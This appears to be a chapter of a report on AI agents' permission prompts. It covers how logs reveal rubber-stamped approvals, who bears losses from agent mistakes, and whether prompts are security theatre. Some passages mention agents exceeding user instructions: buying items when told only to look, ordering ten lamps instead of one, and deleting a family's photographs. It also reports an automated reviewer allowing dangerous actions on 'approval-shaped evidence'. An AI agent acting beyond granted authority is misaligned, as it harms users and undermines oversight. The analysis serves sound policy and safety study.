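Patterns in how people answer are more informative than the overall rate, although each has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | What the log must contain | Pattern that suggests rubber-stamping | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approval rate by risk level** | The answer and the type of action | The same rate for running tests and for changing a live database | The user had asked for the risky action |
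| **Decision time against reading time** | The time between prompt and answer, and the prompt's length | One-second approvals of long, unfamiliar commands | The user had read the command before the prompt appeared |
| **Sensitivity to content** | The full command | The same answer, just as fast, when a familiar command has a dangerous target | The prompt doesn't reveal the difference |
| **Change with the number of prompts** | The order of the answers | Refusals and decision times fall during a session | Later prompts repeat earlier ones |
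| **Details opened** | Clicks that expand a command or preview a file | The user never opens them, even for scripts | The summary was enough, or the user read the file elsewhere |
| **Standing allow-rules** | New rules and changes of mode | A very broad rule soon after a run of prompts | The agent works in a disposable environment |
| **Approvals soon reversed** | Interruptions, undo commands and restored files | Many reversals within minutes of approval | Trying something and undoing it is a normal way to work |

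*Risk level* is fairly easy to study because Claude Code can record a broad category for each shell command, such as version control or package management, without recording the command itself, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring* page. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 21% of developers said they often approved requests to read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for requests to access the internet, external services or connected tools. Developers seem to take more care when the stakes are higher, though many still approve sensitive requests with little review.

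How carefully developers review code is a poor guide to how carefully they approve agents' actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Their sample wasn't representative, and all of these figures are self-reported.

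To measure *decision time*, Claude Code can log how long it waited for an answer. Short waits are more informative than long ones. At four words a second, a 40-word prompt takes ten seconds to read, so someone who approves it in one second can't have read it all. A ten-minute wait may only mean that the user was away. Long waits can also make the average misleading. If a user makes 99 approvals in one second each and another in an hour, the average is 37 seconds, but the median of one second describes that user much better.

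*Sensitivity to content* is the most direct signal because it shows whether the user's answer depends on the prompt. Someone who has approved `rm -rf build` 50 times and approves `rm -rf ~`, which deletes their home folder, at the same speed probably isn't reading. But ordinary logs contain few such cases. If one in 1,000 prompts is harmful, a user who answers 50 a day sees a harmful one about every 20 working days. After a year, an employer would have only about a dozen answers to judge that person by. A provider can pool the answers of thousands of users, but this would show how well a prompt works, not which users are careless.

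The number of prompts a user has seen matters because refusals fell as users saw more prompts in Anthropic's coding study. To tell habituation from reasonable learning, an analyst could look only at kinds of command the user hasn't seen before. Someone who has learned which commands are safe should still slow down for these.

Few products seem to record whether users opened an action's details. The fields that Anthropic and OpenAI document for a permission decision don't include this. It may be worth recording, because developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected diffs (the lines a change adds and removes) were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and changes to production settings.

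The breadth of *allow-rules* matters more than their number. A rule that allows a code formatter can replace a hundred needless prompts with one deliberate decision, but a rule that allows Python removes most of the control that prompts provide. Anthropic makes the same distinction in auto mode, which keeps narrow rules but sets aside those it recognises as allowing arbitrary code. A broad rule suggests fatigue if the user wrote it after the thirtieth prompt in an hour, but planning if they wrote it before the work began, for an agent confined to a sandbox.

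*Reversals* are harder to find because someone has to match each approval with a later command that undid it. A low reversal rate isn't very reassuring, since people reverse only the mistakes they notice.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The clearest example of decision times revealing rubber-stamping comes from health insurance. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it, then sent mismatches to a company doctor to deny. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took 10 seconds to sign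 50.

The average is convincing here because, with a mean of 1.2 seconds, at most 2% of the claims can have taken a minute or more, even if the others took no time at all. Other evidence also suggested rubber-stamping. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months, and Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many claims they had handled.

Alan Muney, who led the system's development, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If the list was right, a mismatch needed no medical judgement, and the doctor's signature added nothing except apparent compliance with the rule. But the list could be wrong. After Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, an independent reviewer found that the test had been medically necessary. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining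 them.

Reversals would have shown much less than the decision times did. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so 95% of the denials would have stood even if all of them had been wrong and every appeal had succeeded.

The Cigna doctors rubber-stamped refusals, so the sign to look for is agreement with the machine rather than approval. Their clicks also harmed patients rather than themselves, so they resemble the recruiter who approves an agent's rejections more than a programmer who loses her own files.

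No court seems to have decided whether 1.2 seconds can count as a review. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the patients' claims for denied benefits but let other parts of their class action proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that the system was an "algorithm". The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, according to their *JOINT STIPULATION* (2026).

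### Who holds the logs

The public learned about the 1.2 seconds because reporters saw Cigna's internal records. Someone using an agent may have as little access as the public did to the data that would put her approval in context.

Employers can obtain the most detailed logs. In Claude Code, an administrator can turn on logging for the whole organisation and prevent developers from sending the data elsewhere. Cowork offers this kind of monitoring only on its Team and Enterprise plans, and in Codex it is off by default. After a security alert at OpenAI, an AI system analyses Codex's logs, including approval decisions. The security team then uses this analysis to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from cases that need escalation (OpenAI, 2026). Most developers don't seem to keep such records. Only 20% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing what their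 agents did.

Providers can compare many more users, but often with less detail about each. By default, Codex sends OpenAI anonymous metrics that include the name of the tool the agent used but not the command, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Anthropic's researchers couldn't manually inspect the sessions behind their figures on experience and relied on Claude to classify them.

Privacy also limits which signals anyone can use. To measure whether approvals vary with content, an analyst needs the commands, which may contain passwords or customers' names. Claude Code and Cowork therefore leave commands out of their logs unless an administrator or user chooses otherwise. But Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork says that every event includes the user's email address. By default, then, an employer can see who approved something and when, but not the details of what they approved,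 which makes it hard to judge whether the approval was careless.

In the EU, records linked to a named employee are personal data, so the employer needs a legal basis to analyse them. The employee can generally ask for a copy, which could help her if the employer cites only one entry.

### "User approved" as evidence against the user

In *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, Vaughan (2026) explains how a company can list every shell command that users approved in the past 24 hours. He writes that the company can use such logs to prove that no command ran in production without a matching rule or "an explicit human click". He also suggests storing the records where nobody can alter them, but this can't establish what the user saw or understood. For routine monitoring, Vaughan recommends logging only a sample of events, and a company can't use a sampled log to prove that something never happened.

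A log entry that credits a user with an approval may not mean the user clicked. Claude Code uses the label `user_temporary` both when someone approves a single action and when they allow file edits for the rest of a session. In the command-line program, later edits under that session permission are labeled `config`. But when developers build Claude Code into other software or run it non-interactively, those later edits also carry the user label, according to Anthropic's documentation. In those cases, if someone allows edits for the session and the agent makes 200 more, the log could attribute 201 decisions to a person who saw one prompt. For Cowork, Anthropic lists actions the user approved separately from those that started automatically under existing permissions, which is fairer to the user.

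In a dispute over an approved action, the rest of the log may matter more than the entry for that approval. If the log contains 300 approvals that day at about a second each, an employer could argue that the user was careless. The user could reply that the employer had the same data and knew that nobody could review so many prompts properly. A similar pattern across many users could support a claim that the product was defective. Whoever holds the log has an advantage, because they can produce the single entry and wait for the other side to ask for the rest.

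An unread approval can also make it easier for the agent to do something more harmful later without another prompt, because the agent's automated reviewer may count that approval as evidence for allowing the later action. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had allowed and found that the reviewer sometimes relied on "approval-shaped evidence", such as the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session.

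## Guarantees and chargebacks in place of approval

People argue over what an approval click proves mainly because it can decide who pays for a loss. A guarantee instead makes someone else cover the user's loss, whether or not she approved the action. Card payments have worked roughly this way for decades, and since 2024 UK banks have had to refund most victims of certain scams, even though the victims approved the payments. A guarantee also gives whoever pays for the loss a reason to prevent it, if they can.

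### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In outline:

1. Accidents cost society the harm they do plus whatever people spend on preventing them. The aim is to make the total as small as possible.
2. One party can often reduce the total more cheaply than anyone else. Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider.
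3. People tend to take a precaution only if it saves them more than it costs them. They have little reason to spend money on preventing someone else's loss.
4. The law should therefore place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, even if that party did nothing wrong.

Suppose a shopping agent's mistakes cost the average user $40 a year. She could prevent 60% of that by reading every prompt carefully, which would take $60 worth of her time. The provider could prevent 75% by checking each order against her request, at a cost of $5 per user. (All these numbers are assumptions.)

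| | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody takes precautions** | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| **The user reads every prompt** | $60 | $16 | $76 |
| **The provider checks orders** | $5 | $10 | $15 |

If users bear the losses, they sensibly don't read the prompts, because reading them would cost $60 and save $24. The provider doesn't check orders either, because checking would cost it $5 and save it nothing. If the provider has to refund every loss, it checks orders, because spending $5 saves it $30. Even if it then raises its price by $15 to cover the checks and the remaining refunds, users are $25 better off than before.

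Competition could produce the same result without a guarantee if users knew which agents checked orders and were willing to pay for the checking. But few people can judge how often an agent will make mistakes. A guarantee helps them judge, because it costs more to offer when the agent makes more mistakes.

The provider won't always be the cheapest cost avoider. It does see mistakes across many users and can change the agent, and Anthropic's coding study found that automated review stopped many more dangerous commands than people did. But the user may be the only one who knows that a folder called "old" contains the sole copy of her thesis. If a clear prompt and five seconds of her time would save it, she can prevent the loss more easily than the provider can.

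### How a card payment is reversed

US law limits what cardholders lose when someone uses their card without authority. *The Next AI Frontier*, law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide to purchases by agents, lists the typical limits as $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards if the customer gives her bank adequate notice. The card networks' "zero liability" rules usually spare cardholders even these losses, subject to conditions.

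Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards, a customer's carelessness, such as writing her PIN on her card, doesn't raise the limit on what she can lose to fraud. But she can lose more if she is slow to report the problem, since only she can report it.

Suppose a thief uses stolen card details to buy $400 of lamps online. A *chargeback* moves the loss in stages:

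1. The cardholder disputes the payment, and her bank refunds her.
2. Her bank recovers the $400 from the store's bank under the card network's rules.
3. The store's bank takes the $400 from the store.
4. The store can contest this by producing evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment.

If the store can't produce that evidence, it loses both the lamps and the money. A record of approval therefore still matters, but much of the argument over it is between businesses. The store also has a reason to look for suspicious orders before shipping.

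### A confirmation that openly moves the loss

3-D Secure is the system behind many of the codes and app approvals that banks request during online card payments. When a store uses it, the cardholder's bank checks that the person paying is really the cardholder. If the payment still turns out to be fraudulent, the networks' rules generally leave the loss with that bank instead of the store. The industry calls this a *liability shift*. In the example of the stolen card, the outcomes would usually be as follows:

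| | Store doesn't use 3-D Secure | Store uses 3-D Secure |
|---|---|---|
| **Store** | Loses $400 | Keeps the payment |
| **Cardholder's bank** | Recovers its refund from the store | Loses $400 |
| **Cardholder** | Loses little or nothing | Loses little or nothing |

The shift applies only to fraud, so a customer can still dispute a payment for lamps that never arrive.

This confirmation step both protects against fraud and assigns responsibility for it, and the card industry is open about the second function. The loss shifts to the bank that runs the check, so a bank with weak checks pays for the fraud they miss. When an agent's prompt shifts responsibility, however, the loss moves from the provider that designed the prompt to the user who answered it.

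In *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* (2010), the security researchers Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson criticised 3-D Secure as badly designed and thought it had spread because its incentives suited banks and merchants. Customers were at risk if banks treated a correct password as proof that the cardholder had made the payment. Legal limits on liability for unauthorised payments don't help a customer who can't persuade anyone that a payment was unauthorised.

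### Cash machines in the US and Britain

Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) compared how countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the US, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to show that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson argued that banks in those countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks spent less on security but had less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

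Two cases illustrate the difference. In 1980 a New York court believed a Citibank customer who denied withdrawing $800, despite the bank's computer printouts. In Britain, a police officer named John Munden complained about withdrawals he said he hadn't made, and a court convicted him of attempted fraud in 1994. He won his appeal in 1996, after his building society refused to let the defence examine its computer systems.

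Anderson's comparison supports the cheapest-cost-avoider argument, but it covers only a few countries, whose banks, criminals and cash machines differed in other ways. The UK has since changed its rules on a different kind of fraud, and the data on what happened afterwards are much better.

### How UK banks used warnings to refuse refunds

In a bank-transfer scam, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money, for example by advertising a car that doesn't exist. The victim approves the payment herself, often after seeing a warning, so the usual protection against unauthorised payments doesn't cover her.

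Under a voluntary code that began in May 2019, participating banks promised to refund scam victims who weren't to blame. They could refuse a customer who had ignored an "effective" warning, meaning one specific enough to have a real chance of stopping the scam. But the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between banks and customers, reported in its *Lending Standards Board Review of the Contingent Reimbursement Model Code* (2020) that some banks refused refunds just because a generic warning had been visible. It found that in many of its cases this and other strict readings of the code had "effectively reversed" the presumption that victims should get their money back. The consumer group Which? also complained that banks relied too heavily on victims having ignored warnings.

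The Lending Standards Board, which oversees the code, had told banks to improve, but a follow-up review found they were still placing "disproportionate responsibility" on customers (*LSB issues warning to CRM Code signatories*, 2021).

Critics of agent prompts expect the same thing to happen to users, and the UK's experience shows that the fear is reasonable. Banks there used warnings that had failed to stop a scam as a reason to leave the victim with the loss. Even with this loophole, the code's promise of refunds was much better for customers than no promise. Banks that had joined the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, compared with 17% at most other firms.

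### Mandatory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most scam victims who send money to another UK account. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank each pay half. The refund is capped at £85,000 per claim, and the bank can deduct up to £100. The rules don't cover international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

A bank can still refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, but the bank has to prove this, and it can't use its terms and conditions to shift the burden of proof to the customer. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception Guidance* (2023), a bank shouldn't refuse a refund because the customer ignored warnings that are vague or "routinely accompany most or all transactions of a similar type". Even a customer who ignores a specific warning isn't automatically grossly negligent.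 If regulators applied this standard to agents, a provider couldn't refuse a refund just because the user had approved an "Allow this command?" prompt that appears dozens of times a day.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that losses to these scams were about 21% lower in the policy's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Banks still paid out about the same total as before, because there was less fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a refund rate of 88%, but that excludes losses the scheme doesn't cover.

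Banks also changed how they worked. One firm that hadn't joined the voluntary code said its chief executive led a review of its controls because of the refunds it expected to pay. It added machine-learning models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50% below its forecast. The firm also added warning screens, so guarantees don't necessarily mean fewer warnings. But when a bank has to refund victims even if it warned them, a warning that stops no scams saves it little money.

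The policy took effect everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics instead compared firms that had different rates of fraud before the policy:

| Change in the rate of fraud | Five firms with the highest rates before | Five firms with the lowest rates before |
|---|---|---|
| **Payments their customers received** | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or didn't fall |
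| **Payments their customers sent** | Fell by 43% to 88% | Ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

This pattern fits the incentive argument, because the firms with the most fraud had the most to lose from paying refunds. But firms with unusually high fraud rates tend to move closer to the average anyway, which would also produce some of it. The interviews support the incentive explanation, although banks said they had other reasons to act, such as keeping customers' trust.

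Some fraud probably moved to payments the scheme doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the policy costs banks £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the policy caused all of the rise in international scams, and also reduced scams that victims hadn't yet reported, the result would be between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million. This doesn't count the distress that victims avoid, or any growth in fraud that the policy prevented.

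But in the first half of 2026, losses to bank-transfer scams rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures come from the industry group UK Finance, which includes international payments and counts scams when banks close the claims. Some of the scams may therefore predate the policy, especially investment scams, which victims can take more than a year to report. It is too early to know whether the first-year improvement has lasted. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026.

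The UK's experience is still the best evidence for the critics' claim that providers have less reason to pay for safeguards when users carry the losses. The case for guarantees may be even stronger for agents, because an agent's provider can change the system that made the mistake, while a bank has to refund losses that criminals caused.

### Whether an agent's purchase is authorised

Existing card protections fit agents poorly, because they depend on whether a payment was "unauthorised". A user who gives an agent her card has authorised some purchases, but perhaps not the one it made. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, courts haven't yet applied the ordinary law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

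Under federal credit-card rules, a payment is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Apparent authority is hard to apply to AI agents. If a user tells her agent to find a lamp but not to buy one, the agent has no actual authority to order one. But the store sees only valid card details that she handed over, and could argue that the agent appeared to have her permission.

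The debit-card rules are harsher on customers. If a customer gives someone her card and that person exceeds what she allowed, she is generally liable for the payments until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples. If the same rule covers an agent's provider, telling the agent to spend no more than $100 wouldn't protect her from liability for a $400 order.

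| What happened | Credit card | Debit card |
|---|---|---|
| **A thief uses her card details** | Unauthorised | Unauthorised |
| **Her agent buys a lamp after she told it only to look** | Unsettled | She may be liable |
| **Her agent orders ten lamps instead of one** | Unsettled | She may be liable |
| **She approves the order for ten without reading it** | Almost certainly authorised | Almost certainly authorised |

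An unread click therefore has its clearest effect on a credit-card purchase, where it could turn an arguable claim into a hopeless one.

Extending "unauthorised" to cover agents' mistakes wouldn't solve the problem, because a chargeback could then leave the store with the loss. The store received an ordinary order for ten lamps and couldn't see that the customer had asked for only one, so it is unlikely to be the cheapest cost avoider. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to block or limit agents if they face more chargebacks and can't prove that customers authorised the purchases.

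### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to supply that proof through digitally signed records called mandates. An *intent mandate* records what the user asked for, such as one lamp for under $60. A *cart mandate* records the purchase itself, whether the user approved it or the agent made it within limits the user had set earlier.

Comparing the two would show where an order for ten lamps went wrong. If the cart mandate shows that the agent chose ten by itself, the user has good evidence against the provider. If she signed a cart that listed ten lamps, the same record supports the store and the provider. Luitel (2026) points out in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss.

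Mandates can also prevent harm if someone checks them before the payment goes through. In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, because the store accepts a general permission that the user may have granted weeks earlier. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider attach signed limits to each task and that the store check them at checkout. With a "do not buy" limit, the store would block the sale without asking the user anything. This only works if the provider translates the user's instructions into the right limits, so the user would approve the limits before the agent starts.

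US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel notes that it wouldn't expressly require records that link the user's request to the store's and payment company's records.

### Guarantees for agents in 2026

American Express made the clearest promise in April 2026, when it announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). American Express executive Luke Gebb told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that existing dispute processes cover merchants' errors, but that nobody had worked out what should happen when only the agent is at fault. In that case, the company says it will back both the customer and the merchant.

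American Express' *The next generation of commerce* outlines terms for the protection, which the company plans to offer "in the future". It would apply to US credit cards that the company issues. The agent would have to send American Express a record of the request that the customer had authenticated, and the purchase would have to differ from that request. The customer would first have to try to return the goods. The company could reject claims based on subjective requests, such as one for the "best" lamp.

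This promise puts the loss closer to someone who can prevent it. American Express decides which agents to register and could presumably remove those that make too many mistakes, although it doesn't build the agents itself.

An approval prompt could weaken the protection, though. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet is the first service to use the company's new system for agents, according to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026). The agent prepares an order, and the user can check the final cart and confirm each purchase before checkout. Suppose a user asks for one lamp and then confirms a cart containing ten. If her original request counts as the authenticated one, the guarantee covers the agent's error. If the confirmed cart counts, the purchase matches it and she isn't compensated. The outline terms don't settle which one counts. A guarantee meant to cover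 mistakes that users overlook should use the original request.

Other proposals would make providers put up money in advance. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard, under which an independent account holds the agent's fee until the work passes a check. For tasks that involve moving the user's money, the provider would also post collateral, and the user could buy cover from an underwriter. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Wenyue Hua of Microsoft Research, who described the aim as formalising "what happens financially" when the model isn't perfect. The researchers acknowledge that pricing the risk will be difficult.

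Insurance could work in a similar way if insurers charged less for safer agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers should invest in preventing losses and spread good practice as well as pay claims. But if a provider pays the same premium however many mistakes its agent makes, insurance weakens the incentive that liability was supposed to create.

### Losses with no payment to reverse

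None of these schemes would have restored the Davidovs' photographs. A chargeback works because a payment has a definite amount and can be reversed. When an agent deletes a folder, nobody has received anything to return.

A provider could still promise to pay for data recovery, plus a fixed amount if recovery fails, for example up to $1,000 for recovery and $500 for a permanent loss. Because the amount is fixed, the provider wouldn't have to decide what fifteen years of family photographs are worth. The payment would be too small to compensate many people fully, but a provider with thousands of incidents would have a good reason to keep copies that let users undo deletions, since each deletion undone would save it money.

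Leaks of private information are even harder to remedy, because the provider can't make a stranger forget a message the way it can restore a deleted file. Having to pay users a fixed amount for a leak would give the provider some reason to prevent leaks, but users would have to show that the agent had caused them.

Business losses vary too much for one fixed sum. Deleting a test database may waste an hour of work, while deleting a live one may close a company for a week. A negotiated contract or insurance policy makes more sense, because the business can describe what it could lose and the insurer can require backups.

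### Carelessness, false claims, price and exclusion

People might take less care if someone else pays for their mistakes. In the lamp example, suppose that after the provider's check, a user could prevent half of the remaining $10 in losses by glancing at large orders, which takes $2 worth of her time. Under a full guarantee she has no financial reason to do so, which adds $3 to the total cost, far less than the $25 the guarantee saves. If she had to bear half of any loss, glancing at large orders would save her $2.50, more than the value of her time.

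Frontier Economics found no evidence that UK customers had become more careless. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, but that low rate is weak evidence, because banks said this exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy in January 2025, and a guarantee can't make people less careful if they don't know about it. A heavily advertised guarantee for agents might have a larger effect on how careful users are.

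False claims about payments also look manageable. UK banks rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, though some banks suspected more fraud than they could prove. An agent's provider should often have better evidence than a bank, since it may hold the user's request and a record of what the agent did. Users could more easily cheat a guarantee for deleted files by exaggerating what the files were worth, which is another reason to pay a fixed amount.

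A guarantee will raise prices, but for ordinary shopping the increase could be small. If one purchase in 2,000 goes wrong and the average refund is $80, refunds cost four cents per purchase. The increase could be larger for coding agents. If one user in 100,000 loses a database worth $1 million each month, full cover would cost $10 per user per month, or half of a $20 subscription. These rates are assumptions too. A cap on claims would help. The UK's £85,000 limit covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full and still prevents a single huge claim from ruining a small firm. Without a guarantee, users bear the same losses, but the losses fall on an unlucky few and aren't included in the price.

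The most serious objection seems to be that providers who pay for mistakes may turn away people likely to make claims, or refuse to let their agents do anything risky. UK payment firms and other interested parties raised a similar concern about banks dropping high-risk customers, although Frontier Economics found no clear evidence of serious market harm in the first year. The UK also stops banks from using the caution exception against customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. That rule protects these customers after a scam but makes them more expensive to serve.

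In November 2026 JPMorgan Chase was already blocking agents from shopping with card details that its customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Blocking a risky way to pay may be sensible if customers have a safer one. But a blind customer who relies on an agent to use shopping websites could lose much more from the block than someone who can easily shop without one.

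## Security theatre, and tests that separate protection from liability cover

Most agents come without a guarantee, so it still matters what their prompts achieve. People often dismiss a safety measure by calling it *security theatre*. The security expert Bruce Schneier coined the phrase in 2003, and his definition has since shifted. In 2007, in *In Praise of Security Theater*, he defined it by its purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". In 2009, in *Beyond Security Theater*, he defined it by its effect, as measures that make people feel safer "without doing anything to actually improve their security". His examples include photo ID checks in office lobbies and the National Guard troops posted with unloaded guns in US airports after the September 2001 attacks.

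The difference matters for agent prompts because outsiders can rarely establish why a company added a prompt, but they can measure what it does. Under the strict 2009 wording, a prompt that stops one dangerous command in seven isn't theatre, because it has some effect, though it might still be a poor use of everyone's time.

### Reassuring users

Schneier used to treat security theatre as pure waste. He changed his mind after visiting a maternity ward where every baby wore an electronic ankle bracelet that set off an alarm at the door. There were about 233 infant abductions in the US over 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. The bracelets could prevent very little harm, but they were cheap, and they calmed mothers whenever staff took a baby away for tests. Schneier concluded that theatre can be worthwhile when people feel less safe than they are,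 because it makes their sense of safety more accurate.

Some users of agents may be in that position. Someone afraid to let an agent touch any of her files might learn from a week of prompts that it mostly acts sensibly. But many users may already be too confident, like the participants in Yan's experiment, who felt highly in control whichever design they used.

*Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report on one of his talks, describes an objection from the audience that if the real danger grows, people will still feel reassured and underestimate it. That seems likely with agents, which tend to gain access to more accounts and files over time while the confirmation prompt looks the same.

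### Satisfying auditors and courts

A measure can also be *compliance theatre*, meaning that it exists mainly to satisfy people who check up on an organisation. The best research on this is by the sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues, who studied it in US employment law and call it symbolic compliance.

Civil rights laws barred employers from discriminating but were vague about what compliance required. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and equal opportunity offices. Some of these changed little, because the offices had no real authority or managers ignored the policies. But such structures spread, and lawyers and judges came to see them as signs of a law-abiding employer. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred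 from the mere presence of these structures that an employer hadn't discriminated. They were most likely to do this when the employee had little power, or when the case depended on something a judge couldn't observe, such as a manager's motive.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on a structure, such as a grievance procedure, without examining whether it worked. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. The study can't fully establish that this deference caused the wins, since a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its grievance procedure as an extra reason.

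An approval log could tempt courts and auditors in the same way. A judge can't observe whether a user understood a prompt, but can easily see the words "user approved". Hossain and colleagues point out that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to something the user forbade, and that reviewers can find this in a full log only if they reconstruct what happened. An auditor who only checks that each action has an approval would find nothing wrong. We don't yet know whether courts will defer to these logs. The jury in *Benavides* didn't treat Tesla's warnings as a complete defence, and the EU's new product liability directive discourages courts from giving warnings that much weight.

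Security theatre and compliance theatre can occur together. The bracelets in Schneier's example reassured mothers, but he noted that they would also help a hospital in front of a jury with "a weeping mother on the stand". We can tell the two apart by asking who has to see the measure for it to work. A prompt that left no record could reassure users but would be useless to an auditor, who might instead be satisfied by a log that users never see.

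### Theatre without bad intent

In an essay for *Rossfest Festschrift* (Stajano, 2025), a volume in memory of Ross Anderson, John Kelsey and Schneier explain how well-meaning designers end up with measures like these. They borrow the writer Randy Steve Waldman's term "rational astrology" for something people treat as effective for social or institutional reasons, whatever the evidence. For example, many organisations demand passwords with symbols and digits even where this makes attacks no harder, because following a familiar rule is easier than defending a better one. If something goes wrong, the designer escapes blame and the organisation can tell "a judge and jury" that it did all it could, while users have to remember passwords under a rule they had no say in.

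A rational astrology, meaning a measure chosen for reasons other than its effectiveness, may still work. Kelsey and Schneier think that many in security do, because obvious failures create pressure for change. But because of those other reasons, a measure's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

Some designers of agents openly use confirmation to assign responsibility. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around agents, would let them carry out low-risk, reversible actions by themselves. It would require a person to confirm signing contracts, transferring money and changing live systems, partly because such decisions need a "responsibility anchor". This is a legitimate reason to require confirmation, because someone has to be the tenant when an agent signs a lease.

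Calling a prompt theatre is therefore a hypothesis about its effects, and the people responsible for the prompt may be surprised if it proves correct. In 2007 Kip Hawley, the head of the US Transportation Security Administration, told the *New York Times* that "Taking lighters away is security theater", according to Barry Popik's *Security Theater*, which collects early uses of the phrase. His agency had been enforcing a ban on lighters, which it lifted after finding that the ban did little to make flying safer.

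### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares three hypotheses about the main effect of a prompt. A prompt could have more than one of these effects.

| Test | Prompts prevent harm | Prompts reassure users | Prompts provide legal cover | Run on agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomise whether the prompt appears** | Less harm with prompts | Same harm, but users feel safer | Same harm, but more recorded approvals | Not in real use |
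| **Insert seeded tests** | Users refuse dangerous actions far more often than ordinary ones | Little difference | Little difference | Yes, in a test environment |
| **Compare where prompts appear** | Before actions that are hard to undo | Before actions that make users nervous | Before actions that expose the provider to claims | Only in part |
| **Keep the prompt and change who pays** | Little change | Little change | The provider redesigns or drops the prompt | No |
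| **Vary the click in a story about harm** | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | People blame the user more after a click | No |

### Randomise whether the prompt appears

The most direct test would be to show confirmation prompts to a random half of users and count the harm in each half. Both halves would need the same model with the same instructions, including any confirmation policy. Researchers would also have to count everyone in their original group, even users who turned prompts off. Dropping those users would leave mostly patient people in the prompt group, and they may be careful in other ways too.

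Nobody seems to have run this test on an agent in real use. Anthropic counted real harm when it compared flagged sessions, but the users had chosen their own mode. Hossain and colleagues measured executed unsafe effects rather than refusals, and found that their monitor sharply reduced those effects when it acted as a gate. But the monitor is software that detects a forbidden workflow, so we can't infer from this result how much harm an ordinary confirmation prompt prevents.

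The main obstacle is the number of sessions required. Suppose five in 10,000 sessions without prompts end in serious harm. If prompts halved that rate, researchers would need about 94,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If prompts prevented only 14% of the harm, they would need about 1.5 million in each group. Only a large provider has that many sessions, and it would also need a reliable way to recognise harm.

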